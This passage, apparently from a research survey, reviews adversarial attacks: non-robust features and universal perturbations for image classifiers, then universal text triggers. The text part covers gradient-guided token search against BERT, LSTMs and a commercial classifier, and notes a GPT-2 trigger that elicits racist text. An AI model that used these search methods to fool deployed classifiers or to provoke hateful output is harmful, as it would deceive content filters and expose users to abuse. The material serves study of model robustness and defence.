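Their definitions cover two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if, averaged over images,

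E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation δ for every image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose two features both average 0.6. An attacker who can shift the first by at most 0.2 leaves its average at 0.4 or above, so that feature is robust. If the attacker can shift the second by 2, its average can fall to −1.4, and the feature then points to the wrong class.

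### Learning from wrong labels

To show that real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing else predicted the label:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original images.
2. For each training image, choose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as the next class on the list.
3. Compute a small perturbation that makes the classifier give the image the target label.
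4. Store the perturbed image with the target as its label.
5. Train a new network on the stored images and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, who may see a dog labelled "cat" or a ship labelled "frog". The new networks still learned to classify normal photographs, as the table of test accuracies shows. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

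| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabelled, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Relabelled, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed-target version gives lower accuracy but is the stricter test. If every dog is labeled as the next class, a network that learns what dogs look like will misclassify real dogs. To reach 43.7% accuracy, a network has to learn from the perturbations despite the misleading visible objects.

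With random targets, some of the accuracy can come from robust features. Suppose a robust feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. Random relabelling removes the correlation between the feature and the label, but the attack then adds 0.1 to the images relabelled as cats and subtracts 0.1 from those relabelled as dogs. A new network can learn this weak correlation and apply it to clean photographs, where the feature has its full strength. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured the effect with a linear classifier that could use only provably robust features. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the random-target set, but 6.8%, worse than guessing, after training on the fixed-target set.

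### Perturbations that teach nothing

Some perturbations fool a network without containing anything that another network can learn. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) made such perturbations by changing the attack's objective, so that each one pushed the attacked network towards the target while ten other networks, trained on the same task, kept the correct label. These perturbations succeeded on the attacked network 98.6% of the time. On a freshly trained network they succeeded 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary perturbations. In the fixed-target experiment, a new network trained on images with these perturbations reached a test accuracy of 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for ordinary ones, because it had learned the visible objects under their wrong labels.

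Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, that such "bugs" exist and said they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to features. They added that the perturbations that models failed to learn from were the ones that failed to transfer to other models. Ilyas and colleagues had likewise found that, of five network designs, the ones that learned most from a ResNet-50's perturbations were also the easiest to fool with them.

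The basic findings held up when Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Accuracy was 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones, compared with 11.3% and 7.8% for perturbations designed not to transfer. They used only input-specific perturbations, so their results confirm one half of Park and colleagues' comparison.

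*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) offers a rival explanation for why the relabelling experiment works. It pictures the photographs as lying on a sheet, with the decision boundary passing just below the cats and just above the other class. The attack pushes each cat down through the boundary and each image of the other class up through it, and both get new labels. A second network that separates the pushed images has to place its boundary about where the first one was, so the original cats are on the correct side even if the perturbations contain no features of cats. This account is harder to reconcile with Nakkiran's perturbations, which also pushed images across the first network's boundary, but from which the second network learned almost nothing.

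### Recognisable patches

Park and colleagues used the same attack throughout and varied only K, the number of images that shared a perturbation. They used projected gradient descent to lower the average cross-entropy loss for a target class over the K images. The perturbation is input-specific when K is 1 and universal when K is large. Their main images came from ImageNet-M10, which groups 60 ImageNet classes into ten, such as birds, trucks and fungi. They attacked a ResNet-18 that classified 95.7% of the test images correctly. With pixel values from 0 to 1, they limited the perturbation's ℓ2 norm to 6.0, about three quarters of the 2017 limit.

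When Park and colleagues magnified the universal perturbations, they could make out bird heads, mushrooms and the outlines of cars. The input-specific ones looked like noise. To find out whether the network responded to the recognisable parts, they cut 64 random patches of 80 by 80 pixels from each universal perturbation and added each patch separately to the test images. They scaled the ℓ2 patches to the same norm so that differences in strength wouldn't affect the comparison. The patches that most often produced the target label also looked most like the target class, a property they call semantic locality.

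The researchers judged the likeness by eye and did not ask independent viewers. The less recognisable patches also had some effect. In perturbations with an ℓ∞ limit, blanking out the weakest patches or replacing them with copies of the strongest lowered the success rate.

Input-specific perturbations may also contain recognisable shapes, hidden by noise. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) averaged 2,700 untargeted perturbations for the same photograph, computed on 270 networks using ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph for each. The average showed a faint negative of the photographed object. People who saw only this average picked the object's class from 20 options 80.7% of the time. Another classifier, used instead of human judges, did no better than guessing on perturbations from a single network. With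 targeted attacks, averaging brought out features of the target class only when it was close to the original class. When the attack changed a hen to a cock, the averaged perturbation gave the hen a larger, redder crest. For a car and a snake, the networks' perturbations differed and tended to cancel out.

A universal perturbation has to work on many images, which may suppress noise much as averaging over many networks does. But universal perturbations do not always have a recognisable shape. Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, computed targeted universal perturbations for two networks that classified pictures of letters. For the network trained only on letters, the perturbation for "A" showed the edges of an A. For the network first trained on ImageNet and then adjusted to letters, it looked like noise, although the network labelled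 the noise "A" with 100% confidence. Small input-specific perturbations also reduced the second network's accuracy from 99.9% to 2.9%, but barely affected the first network. The appearance of a universal perturbation thus depends on which features the network has learned to use.

### Shifting the pattern

Park and colleagues also measured spatial invariance. For 256 test images, they shifted each image's own perturbation horizontally and vertically in steps of four pixels while keeping the image in place. Pixels pushed off one edge wrapped around to the opposite edge. Once the shift exceeded eight pixels, the input-specific perturbations produced the target label only 10% of the time, which is chance level. Universal perturbations became less effective but still worked after much larger shifts.

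Park and colleagues explain why one would expect this. Shifting a photograph ten pixels to the left gives another plausible photograph, so a universal perturbation v should work on it too. Shifting the sum back ten pixels to the right returns the photograph to its original position and leaves v ten pixels to the right of where it was. A network that largely ignores position will give the same label, so the shifted v must also be a universal perturbation. Spatial invariance therefore follows from universality and the network's tolerance of shifts, and it would hold even if the pattern looked nothing like a bird.

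The results suggest that input-specific perturbations depend on the match between image and perturbation. When Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured whole adversarial images, changing photograph and perturbation together, the attacked network still gave the target label 95.1% of the time. This agrees with the logit comparisons, in which an input-specific perturbation produced the target's features only when combined with its own image.

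### What new networks learned

Park and colleagues found that a new network learned less from universal perturbations than from image-specific ones in all three settings they tried, even though universal perturbations look more like their target classes. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered test images after training with random targets.

| Images and size limit | Input-specific | Universal |
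|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-M10, ℓ2 of 6.0 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| ImageNet-M10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 1.0 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

The universal figures are very low. A ResNet-18 gets more than 30% when only the classifier on top is trained and the internal weights stay at their random starting values. Differences in the success or number of training examples do not explain the gap, because the researchers dropped the images on which universal perturbations fail and cut the input-specific training set to match.

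Robust features could account for all of the small universal signal, so Park and colleagues repeated the ℓ∞ experiment with fixed targets. Accuracy fell from 26.5% to 19.1%, but if robust features were the only source of the signal, it should have fallen below 10%. The researchers also trained a linear classifier on the relabelled images using the internal features of existing networks. Features from an ordinary ResNet-18 gave 36.9% accuracy, and those from an adversarially trained network gave 22.3%. Robust features may supply a good part of the signal, but the fixed-target result shows that non-robust features contribute too.

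The recognisable shapes also seem to be non-robust features. The researchers magnified a universal perturbation for "bird", which contains faint bird heads that people can recognise. The ordinary network responded more strongly as the perturbation grew, but an adversarially trained network, which is trained to resist small perturbations, did not respond at any strength they tried.

The gap might reflect a lack of variety. In the input-specific training set, every image has its own perturbation, so a new network sees thousands of versions of whatever makes an image birdlike. The universal set uses one perturbation for a whole batch of images, to save computing time. A network can fit those labels by recognising a few patterns, which real photographs of birds may not contain. Crawford and colleagues give this as one reason why a network might learn little from perturbations even if they use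 real features. Park and colleagues found that adding more universal perturbations raised accuracy only marginally, but this may not have added much variety, because separately computed perturbations for one target look much alike even when the attack penalises similarity. The 23.2% is therefore better evidence that universal perturbations use a narrow selection of a class's features than that each of those features predicts the class poorly.

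All these experiments used targeted perturbations and ten classes. Building the relabelled sets for the full ImageNet would have taken too much computation. Park and colleagues expect untargeted universal perturbations to behave similarly, since these also push most images towards one label, but they did not test any.

### From one image to 256

Park and colleagues next varied the number of images that share a perturbation and repeated the relabelling experiment for each.

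| Images sharing a perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

The whole series used one set of training options, which may be why 256 images gave 19.1% when the best universal result was 23.2%. Accuracy drops by 17 points when a second image shares the perturbation, stays about level up to eight images, and falls by another 36 points between eight and 32. Recognisable shapes become obvious only from about 64 images, when most of what a new network could have learned is already gone, so the shapes can't have displaced it.

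Park and colleagues suggest that the first drop occurs because a shared perturbation has to interact with different non-robust features in each image, which changes what kind of perturbation works. Having to split one size budget between two images does not seem to explain the drop. Splitting it would in effect give each image a perturbation of half the length, but when they halved the limit for single images to 3.0, accuracy was 76.6%, slightly higher than at the full length.

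Making the images more alike helped only a little. Perturbations shared by images of one class gave 23.9%, and those shared by images of one subclass, such as terriers, gave 27.1%, so the range of objects explains little of the loss. Even perturbations computed from many altered copies of a single photograph showed similar, though fainter, shapes.

### Weaker transfer between networks

If transfer depends on features that networks share, universal perturbations should also transfer less than input-specific ones. Park and colleagues tested this on a VGG16 and on a second ResNet-18 with different random starting weights. They counted only images that had fooled the original network and did not already belong to the target class. The universal perturbations produced the target label less often than the input-specific ones for all ten target classes on both networks.

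The result for the second ResNet-18 is more surprising, because the two networks had the same design and training data. The features in a universal perturbation apparently depend in part on randomness in training. This is consistent with the frequent transfer in the 2017 experiment, which counted any change of label. Targeted universal perturbations can still transfer well, since those computed on CLIP later caused many ImageNet classifiers to predict the target label.

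Universal perturbations can therefore dominate one network's logits and still contain little information that other networks use. Zhang and colleagues' logit comparisons measured how strongly one network responds to a pattern, while the relabelling and transfer experiments measured whether the pattern contains information that a different network can use.

Even the features in input-specific perturbations are less widely shared than the relabelling experiment suggests. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built CIFAR-10 images whose labels matched only non-robust features. They trained networks on these images in several ways, some of which use no labels, such as predicting the hidden parts of an image. They then measured how accurately a linear classifier could label images from the resulting representations, as a fraction of its accuracy after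 training on the original photographs. With the least successful method, this fraction was 0.31 for non-robust features and 0.79 for robust ones.

Adversarial examples also transferred well between three label-trained networks of different designs, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training. The universal perturbations in Park and colleagues' comparison transferred poorly even though all the networks learned from labels, a condition that favours transfer.

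## Universal triggers for text classifiers and readers

Each image attack described so far adds one fixed grid of numbers to every picture. This works because the pictures all have the same number of pixels and almost any pattern of pixel values is a valid image. The method can't be applied directly to text, because sentences vary in length and adding two words together does not give a third word. In 2019, three groups of researchers found ways to make one change work on many texts. One group added a fixed vector to every token's embedding inside the model. The other two searched for a short sequence of words to attach to any text.

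Added words have no norm to limit, so the natural measure of a trigger's size is its number of tokens. Finding a trigger is also harder than finding an image perturbation, because an attacker cannot take small steps through the roughly 28 trillion three-token sequences that a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens allows.

### One vector for every token

Gao and Oates (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, stayed closest to the image attack. Their target was BERT, a language model that they had trained further on each of four classification tasks. If a text has the embeddings e₁, …, e_m, the perturbed text has the embeddings

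e₁ + δ, …, e_m + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The vector δ is the same for every token of every text, so it fits texts of any length. The total change to a text of m tokens has an ℓ2 norm of √m · ‖δ‖, so it grows with the length of the text. If ‖δ‖ is 0.2, the total is 0.63 for ten tokens and 2 for a hundred. Gao and Oates found δ with the same kind of projected gradient steps that attackers use for images.

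The table gives BERT's accuracy on two of the tasks. In SST-2, the classifier decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. In QNLI, it decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

| Largest norm of δ | SST-2 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 92.9% | 91.8% |
| 0.05 | 89.2% | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 82.3% | 89.7% |
| 0.15 | 70.4% | 84.4% |
| 0.2 | 58.5% | 49.9% |

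Guessing would give about 50% accuracy on either task. A random vector of the same length as δ changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points, so the direction of δ matters far more than its length.

Gao and Oates also tried giving each token in the vocabulary its own perturbation. In principle, this attack is at least as strong as using a shared vector, because the attacker could still give every token the same vector. But it left accuracy on QNLI at 90.8%, compared with 49.9% for the shared vector. The attacker probably had too little data, since only the few texts that contain a rare token help to adjust its vector, whereas every token in every text helps to adjust the shared one.

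People don't see embeddings, so "imperceptible" needs another definition here. Gao and Oates measured how many of a token's five nearest neighbours in the embedding space stay the same after the shift. At a norm of 0.2, tokens kept on average 84% of their neighbours on SST-2 and 88% on QNLI. The shift is therefore small compared with the spacing between tokens in the vocabulary, but this doesn't measure what a person would notice.

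Gao and Oates turned δ into text that an attacker could type by replacing one token per sentence with the vocabulary token closest to the original token's shifted embedding. They gave a few successful examples but no success rate. The examples come from a task that involves classifying sentences as linguistically acceptable or unacceptable. In one of them, "the bears sniffed" became "a bears sniffed", and BERT's prediction changed from acceptable to unacceptable, which is the correct label for the new sentence.

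### Stepping to the nearest word

In *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for words that an attacker could type. They start by inserting a few random words into each training text. They then repeatedly shift the embedding of each added word along the gradient and replace the result with the vocabulary word whose embedding points in the most similar direction. This replacement serves the same purpose as projection in an image attack, except that it returns the vector to the nearest word instead of to a size limit.

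A step has to be long enough to make a different word the nearest one. Suppose the current word has the embedding (1, 0), another word has (0, 1), and the gradient of the loss is (0.5, −1). To lower the loss, an attacker takes a step of size α to (1 − 0.5α, α). With α = 0.1 this is (0.95, 0.1), which is still closest to (1, 0), so replacing it with the nearest word undoes the step. The word at (0, 1) becomes closer only when α exceeds two thirds. Short steps never accumulate, because each one starts again from a real word's embedding. Behjati and colleagues found that a step size of 1 suited their vocabulary.

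They tested the attack on AG News, a collection of news items in four categories, using LSTMs, networks that process a text one word at a time. The table shows accuracy by the number of added words and their position. The bidirectional LSTM processes each text in both directions.

| Added words | LSTM, at the beginning | LSTM, in the middle | LSTM, at the end | Bidirectional LSTM, at the beginning |
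|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 93.4% | 93.4% | 93.2% |
| 1 | 49.7% | 92.0% | 88.7% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 25.4% | 51.0% | 45.9% | 28.5% |
| 5 | 25.8% | 29.0% | 27.1% | 25.0% |

Placing the single word "abandonware" at the beginning of the text nearly halved the LSTM's accuracy. The effect depended on the position and the network. One word in the middle had almost no effect, and one at the beginning lowered the bidirectional LSTM's accuracy by only four points. With five-word triggers, the differences between positions and networks nearly disappeared. Five random words lowered accuracy by only 5%.

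As in the ImageNet experiment, the untargeted attack produced a dominant label, always science and technology. A classifier that gave every item that label would have an accuracy of 25%. Targeted attacks were less effective for other categories. Three added words lowered accuracy to 26.8% when the target was science and technology, but only to 69.2% when it was sport.

### Choosing by predicted loss

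Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, introduced the name "universal adversarial triggers". Their objective is

minimize over t_adv the average over t of L( ỹ, f(t_adv; t) ).

Here t is a text from the dataset, t_adv is the trigger, and the semicolon stands for joining the two. L is the loss for ỹ, the label the attacker wants. Instead of moving through the embedding space and looking for a word nearby, Wallace and colleagues estimate the effect of every possible replacement. Let e be the embedding of a token in the current trigger, and let ∇L be the gradient of the loss with respect to e, averaged over a batch of texts. The rule is to choose the token whose embedding e′ minimizes

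(e′ − e) · ∇L.

HotFlip uses the same first-order estimate of the change in the loss for single texts, but here the gradient is averaged, so the chosen token has to help on most texts in the batch.

For e = (1, 0) and ∇L = (0.5, −1), three candidates have these scores:

| Candidate e′ | e′ − e | Estimated change in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1.5 |
| (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| (1, −1) | (0, −1) | 1 |

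The rule selects (0, 1), the only candidate with a predicted fall in the loss. But (0, 1) is 1.4 units from e, which may be too far for the estimate to be reliable. If the loss is now 2, the predicted loss after the swap is 0.5, but the true loss might be 2.5 because the loss curves in between. The rule also has no penalty for distance. A token at (0, 3) would score −3.5 and beat (0, 1), although the estimate is less reliable further from e.

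Wallace and colleagues therefore use the rule only to make a shortlist, and rank the shortlisted tokens by their true loss:

1. Fill the trigger with a common word such as "the" and join it to a batch of texts.
2. Compute the average gradient at each position in the trigger.
3. At the first position, shortlist the tokens with the lowest estimates, typically 20.
4. Try each of them in the trigger, compute the true loss on the batch, and keep the best version or the best few.
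5. Do the same at the remaining positions, then repeat the process with new batches.

If the attacker keeps five versions of the trigger at a time, each position needs about 100 true evaluations instead of one for every token in the vocabulary. Checking more shortlisted tokens greatly strengthened the attack on a sentiment classifier. Keeping several versions made little difference against that classifier but helped a lot on reading comprehension, presumably because the longer triggers for that task need words that work together.

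Wallace and colleagues also tried a method like that of Behjati and colleagues, which takes a small step along the gradient and then moves to the nearest token. The first-order rule converged faster.

### Sentiment and inference

The first target was an LSTM that labelled film reviews positive or negative. The three-word trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" lowered its accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and another three-word trigger lowered its accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers had more effect. On positive reviews, one word reduced accuracy to 46% and ten words reduced it to 13%.

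A second sentiment classifier used ELMo embeddings, which depend on the surrounding words, so Wallace and colleagues had no fixed table of tokens to search and searched over characters instead. A meaningless four-character "word" lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%.

They also attacked natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The sentence pairs came from SNLI, a large dataset for this task. The attackers placed a single word before the hypothesis. They chose it using the gradients of two classifiers, ESIM and DA, and tested whether the attack transferred to a third, DA-ELMo. The table gives accuracy for each correct label.

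| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Entailment | championship | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Neutral | none | 84.6% | 79.7% | 83.0% |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.5% | 8.5% | 13.6% |
| Neutral | sleeps | 4.6% | 14.8% | 22.3% |
| Contradiction | none | 86.3% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
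| Contradiction | joyously | 73.3% | 70.9% | 60.7% |

Adding a single word to entailment pairs reduced the accuracy of all three classifiers to nearly zero. The new label depended on the word. DA labelled 99.4% of these pairs as contradictions with "nobody" and 98.4% as neutral with "championship". Triggers were much less effective on contradiction pairs.

The attack transferred almost perfectly to DA-ELMo on entailment, even though the attackers never used that model's gradients. But DA-ELMo differs from DA only in its embeddings, and all three classifiers were trained on the same pairs. This makes it an easier test than most of the transfer tests between image networks, which differed more in design.

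### Reading comprehension and text generation

In SQuAD, a reading test for machines, the model gets a paragraph and a question and must select the words in the paragraph that answer it. Wallace and colleagues chose a false answer for each type of question, such as "new york" for questions that begin with "where". They put this answer inside a trigger, optimized the words around it, and placed the trigger before every paragraph. They counted the attack as successful only when the model selected exactly the false answer.

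They computed the triggers on BiDAF, a fairly simple model, and tested them on QANet, which has a different architecture, and on two other versions of BiDAF, one with ELMo embeddings and one that also processes words character by character. In each cell of the table, the first number is the success rate of the full trigger and the second is the rate for the planted answer alone.

| Question type | BiDAF | QANet | ELMo version | Character version |
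|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6% / 0.6% | 14.2% / 3.2% | 49.7% / 12.9% | 20.6% / 0.0% |
| Who | 48.3% / 13.8% | 21.9% / 14.5% | 4.2% / 1.0% | 15.4% / 10.4% |
| When | 44.0% / 28.6% | 20.8% / 19.2% | 31.4% / 26.5% | 18.0% / 7.7% |
| Where | 46.7% / 16.9% | 9.4% / 5.4% | 5.9% / 0.6% | 9.4% / 0.2% |

The words around the planted answer matter a great deal on BiDAF. On the other models, part of the apparent transfer comes from the planted answer alone. QANet chose the false date for 20.8% of "when" questions with the full trigger and for 19.2% with only the date. The "why" trigger transferred better and succeeded more often on the ELMo version than on BiDAF.

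Triggers computed on two BiDAF models with different random starting weights often transferred better than triggers computed on one. The success rate of the "where" trigger on the ELMo version rose from 5.9% to 30.7%, and that of the "who" trigger on the character version rose from 15.4% to 33.5%. On BiDAF itself, the "who" trigger's rate fell from 48.3% to 34.4%. Removing words from a trigger can also raise its success rate. A shortened "where" trigger reached 51.3% on the ELMo version, and a shortened "why" trigger reached 72.9%, but the researchers chose which words to remove by querying that model, so these two rates don't measure transfer to a model they had not queried.

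The attacker can also reuse a trigger for a different answer. When Wallace and colleagues replaced "new york" with "los angeles" in a trigger and kept its other words, the success rate on BiDAF was 49.2%, slightly higher than before. Moving the triggers computed on two models to the end of the paragraph raised the success rate for "why" questions from 31.6% to 37.4% but lowered it for "when" questions from 39.4% to 13.9%.

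Finally, they computed a six-token trigger that made GPT-2, a text generator from OpenAI, produce racist text. They computed it on the version with 117 million parameters and judged 63% of 100 samples from that version to be explicitly racist. The trigger transferred to the 345-million-parameter version, where the share was 58%. The trigger was the only input for these samples, so the rates do not measure how often it works when a user's own text follows it.

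### When the added words change the right answer

For images, a tight limit on the perturbation's norm makes the change hard to see and ensures that the correct label stays the same. Text triggers are plainly visible, and adding a few words to a text can change its meaning. An attack on text therefore has to meet these two requirements separately.

Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, found that many triggers change the correct label. They attacked a fact-checking model, RoBERTa (a successor to BERT), that decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. They used the first-order rule to find single words to place before the claim. Words such as "nobody" and "neither" were among the most effective at changing the model's answer from "supports" to "refutes", but such a word can also make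 a true claim false, in which case "refutes" is correct.

To avoid this, Atanasova and colleagues brought in a second model that rates how similar two sentences are in meaning. They then chose the word that minimizes

(e′ − e) · ∇L + (o′ − o) · ∇L′.

The first term is the usual estimate for the fact-checking model. In the second term, o and o′ are the embeddings of the same tokens in the similarity model, and L′ is low when the added word doesn't change the claim's meaning.

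They measured performance by the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The table gives averages over the ten best words for each attack.

| Attack | F1, no added word | F1, ordinary trigger | F1, trigger that preserves meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports → refutes | 0.938 | 0.060 | 0.702 |
| Refutes → supports | 0.846 | 0.749 | 0.778 |
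| All six directions | 0.866 | 0.602 | 0.763 |

The attack that had seemed strongest lost most of its effect. Among the three best words for each of the six directions, 18 in all, Atanasova and colleagues found eight negations under the ordinary rule and one under the combined rule. They conclude that reversed meaning explains part of the original success. The remaining drop, from 0.866 to 0.763 on average, is better evidence of a weakness in the model, though a similarity rating can't guarantee that the label is unchanged.

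They make the same criticism of the triggers for natural language inference. If the hypothesis "a man is sleeping" becomes "nobody a man is sleeping", a person might also label it a "contradiction", as the classifier does. The trigger "championship" is less clear-cut, but a reader could take it as a detail that the premise does not support and reasonably answer "neutral". The fall in entailment accuracy from about 90% to nearly zero is therefore an upper estimate of how often the classifiers were wrong.

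This problem is obvious in sentiment classification, so Wallace and colleagues banned words from a list of positive and negative terms. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, did not ban such words. They kept only sequences with common grammatical patterns, such as adverb-adjective-noun, and favoured those that GPT-2 gave a high probability. Their triggers lowered accuracy to 4% on positive reviews and 12% on negative ones. One trigger for positive reviews was "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and a person who reads this phrase before a mild compliment might well call the whole text negative.

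Their simpler comparisons support the same conclusion. The trigger "bad bad bad", chosen without any search, reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 37.8%. Words drawn at random from the vocabulary and selected by their loss reduced it to 11.3%, and the method of Wallace and colleagues reduced it to 8.6%, so the gradient adds little once openly negative words are allowed.

Arockiaraj and colleagues also trained a classifier to resist such triggers, computing new ones after every round of training. After 100 rounds, accuracy on negative reviews under attack rose from 3.0% to 48.8%, while accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed about the same. To be robust in this test, a classifier has to ignore open praise at the start of a negative review, and users may not want this.

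### Fluent triggers

Readers and simple programs can usually spot a trigger like "zoning tapping fiennes". Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* that its words have an average frequency of 14 in the review data, compared with 6,700 for words in ordinary reviews. They looked for triggers that read like normal English.

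They searched over the input of a text generator rather than over words. The generator is a network that turns a vector of random numbers, n, into a phrase. They joined the phrase to a batch of texts and computed how the classifier's loss would change with n. Word choice is discrete, so they used a smooth approximation of it for this calculation. They then moved n in the direction that raised the loss, but kept it within an ℓ2 distance of 10 from its starting point, because the generator produces poor text if n moves too far. Like the image attacks, this method uses a norm limit and projection, but here the limit keeps the trigger fluent instead of hard to see.

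They repeated this from 256 starting points and selected the phrase that best balanced low accuracy with low GPT-2 loss, which indicates fluent text. The table compares the resulting eight-word triggers with those from Wallace and colleagues' method.

| Texts | Accuracy without a trigger | Fluent trigger | Wallace and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 89.0% | 27.0% | 15.5% |
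| Negative reviews | 82.6% | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Entailment pairs | 89.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Neutral pairs | 86.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Contradiction pairs | 79.8% | 26.8% | 23.0% |

Making the triggers fluent weakened the attack by at most about 11 percentage points. When raters compared a fluent trigger with one from the older method, they judged the fluent one more natural 78% of the time and the older one 11% of the time. But when they judged complete texts one at a time, they called only 44% of those with fluent triggers natural, compared with 23% for the older method and 83% for unaltered texts. Fluent triggers are therefore harder to notice, but they still make text seem less natural.

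The fluent triggers also transferred, though unevenly. Those computed on an LSTM lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones. Those computed on BERT lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 41 and 25 points, respectively. When two classifiers were trained on different collections of film reviews, triggers computed on one lowered the other's accuracy by 18 to 34 points.

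A fluent trigger may change the correct label because its meaning becomes part of the text, whereas a reader can dismiss nonsense such as "zoning tapping fiennes" as noise. The trigger for positive reviews, "the accident forced the empty windows shut down", contains no word from the banned list but describes something unpleasant. The trigger for entailment pairs is a phrase about some women taking a photo the previous month. Attaching it to a hypothesis adds a claim that the premise probably doesn't support, so entailment may no longer be the right label.

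In *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022) trained LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT for legal text, to detect unfair clauses in websites' terms of service. Consumer groups could use such a classifier, so the companies that write the terms might have a motive to fool it. Inserting the same eight-token trigger in the middle of each unfair clause reduced the classifier's performance on those clauses from 80.1% to 16.9%.

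Many of the triggers Xu and colleagues found contained word fragments, which look like spelling mistakes. Excluding fragments from the search weakened the attack slightly. To measure how noticeable the triggers were, the researchers showed participants four clauses at a time and asked them to pick the altered one. When the search had allowed fragments, people found the altered clause with 21% higher accuracy and answered 19% faster. Longer triggers were more effective against the classifier but generally easier for people to find. The study had only 19 participants, all from the researchers' own circle, so the exact differences are uncertain. Still, asking people to find the altered clause measures noticeability more directly than asking them whether a text seems natural.

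### One suffix for many tasks

Each classifier in the 2019 studies performed a single task. Wallace and colleagues suggested looking for triggers that cause errors on seemingly unrelated tasks, which is easier to test now that one language model can perform many. Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, attacked language models that classify a text by comparing the probabilities of label words. They started with a weighted mixture of tokens at each position of the suffix, adjusted the weights by gradient descent, and then chose one token per position. Suffixes of 4 to 10 tokens lowered accuracy across several tasks and models.

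*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) attacks Jev, a commercial model that answers questions about a text with a probability for each permitted answer. Developers write the questions, so the same model can sort news in one application and patents in another. The attack uses only Jev's output probabilities, without access to its weights or gradients. It covers nine collections of documents, including news items, patents, court decisions and scientific papers, with one yes-or-no question for each collection, such as whether a news text is about sport.

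For each collection, Liu and colleagues used ten documents to search for a single suffix of at most 32 tokens, then added it to new documents that Jev had classified correctly and confidently. The suffixes changed Jev's answer from "yes" to "no" on 114 of these 264 documents (43%). The rate ranged from 10% on news items and abstracts of scientific papers to 67% on patents. Adding a neutral note changed none of the answers, and neither did adding any of five common instructions to give the wrong answer.

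The researchers banned all words that name the subject of the question, so that the right answer would stay the same. For example, a suffix for the sport question could not contain "team" or "league", so it could neither add nor remove a mention of sport. This is a stronger safeguard than banning a list of sentiment words, because a few neutral words at the end of a football report do not change its topic. They left a collection of film reviews out of their totals because they could not guarantee the same for sentiment.

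The universal suffixes worked better than suffixes tailored to single documents, which succeeded on 32%. On one collection of encyclopedia entries, the universal suffixes succeeded on 63% and the tailored ones on 5%. Since the best tailored suffix can't be weaker than a universal one, the tailored search must have stopped too early. It tried up to 2,000 candidates on one document, while the universal search tried up to 5,000 on ten documents. Most of the tailored successes came after the first 1,000 queries, and the success rate was still rising when the search ended.

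Liu and colleagues then tested each suffix, unchanged, on the other eight collections, each with new documents and a new question. On average, a suffix changed 18% of the answers. The most successful suffix, computed on full scientific papers with a question about computer science, changed between 90% and 100% of the answers on five other collections, including news and patents. It accounts for more than a third of all the successful transfers, and the other eight suffixes average at most about 13%.

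## What text triggers exploit

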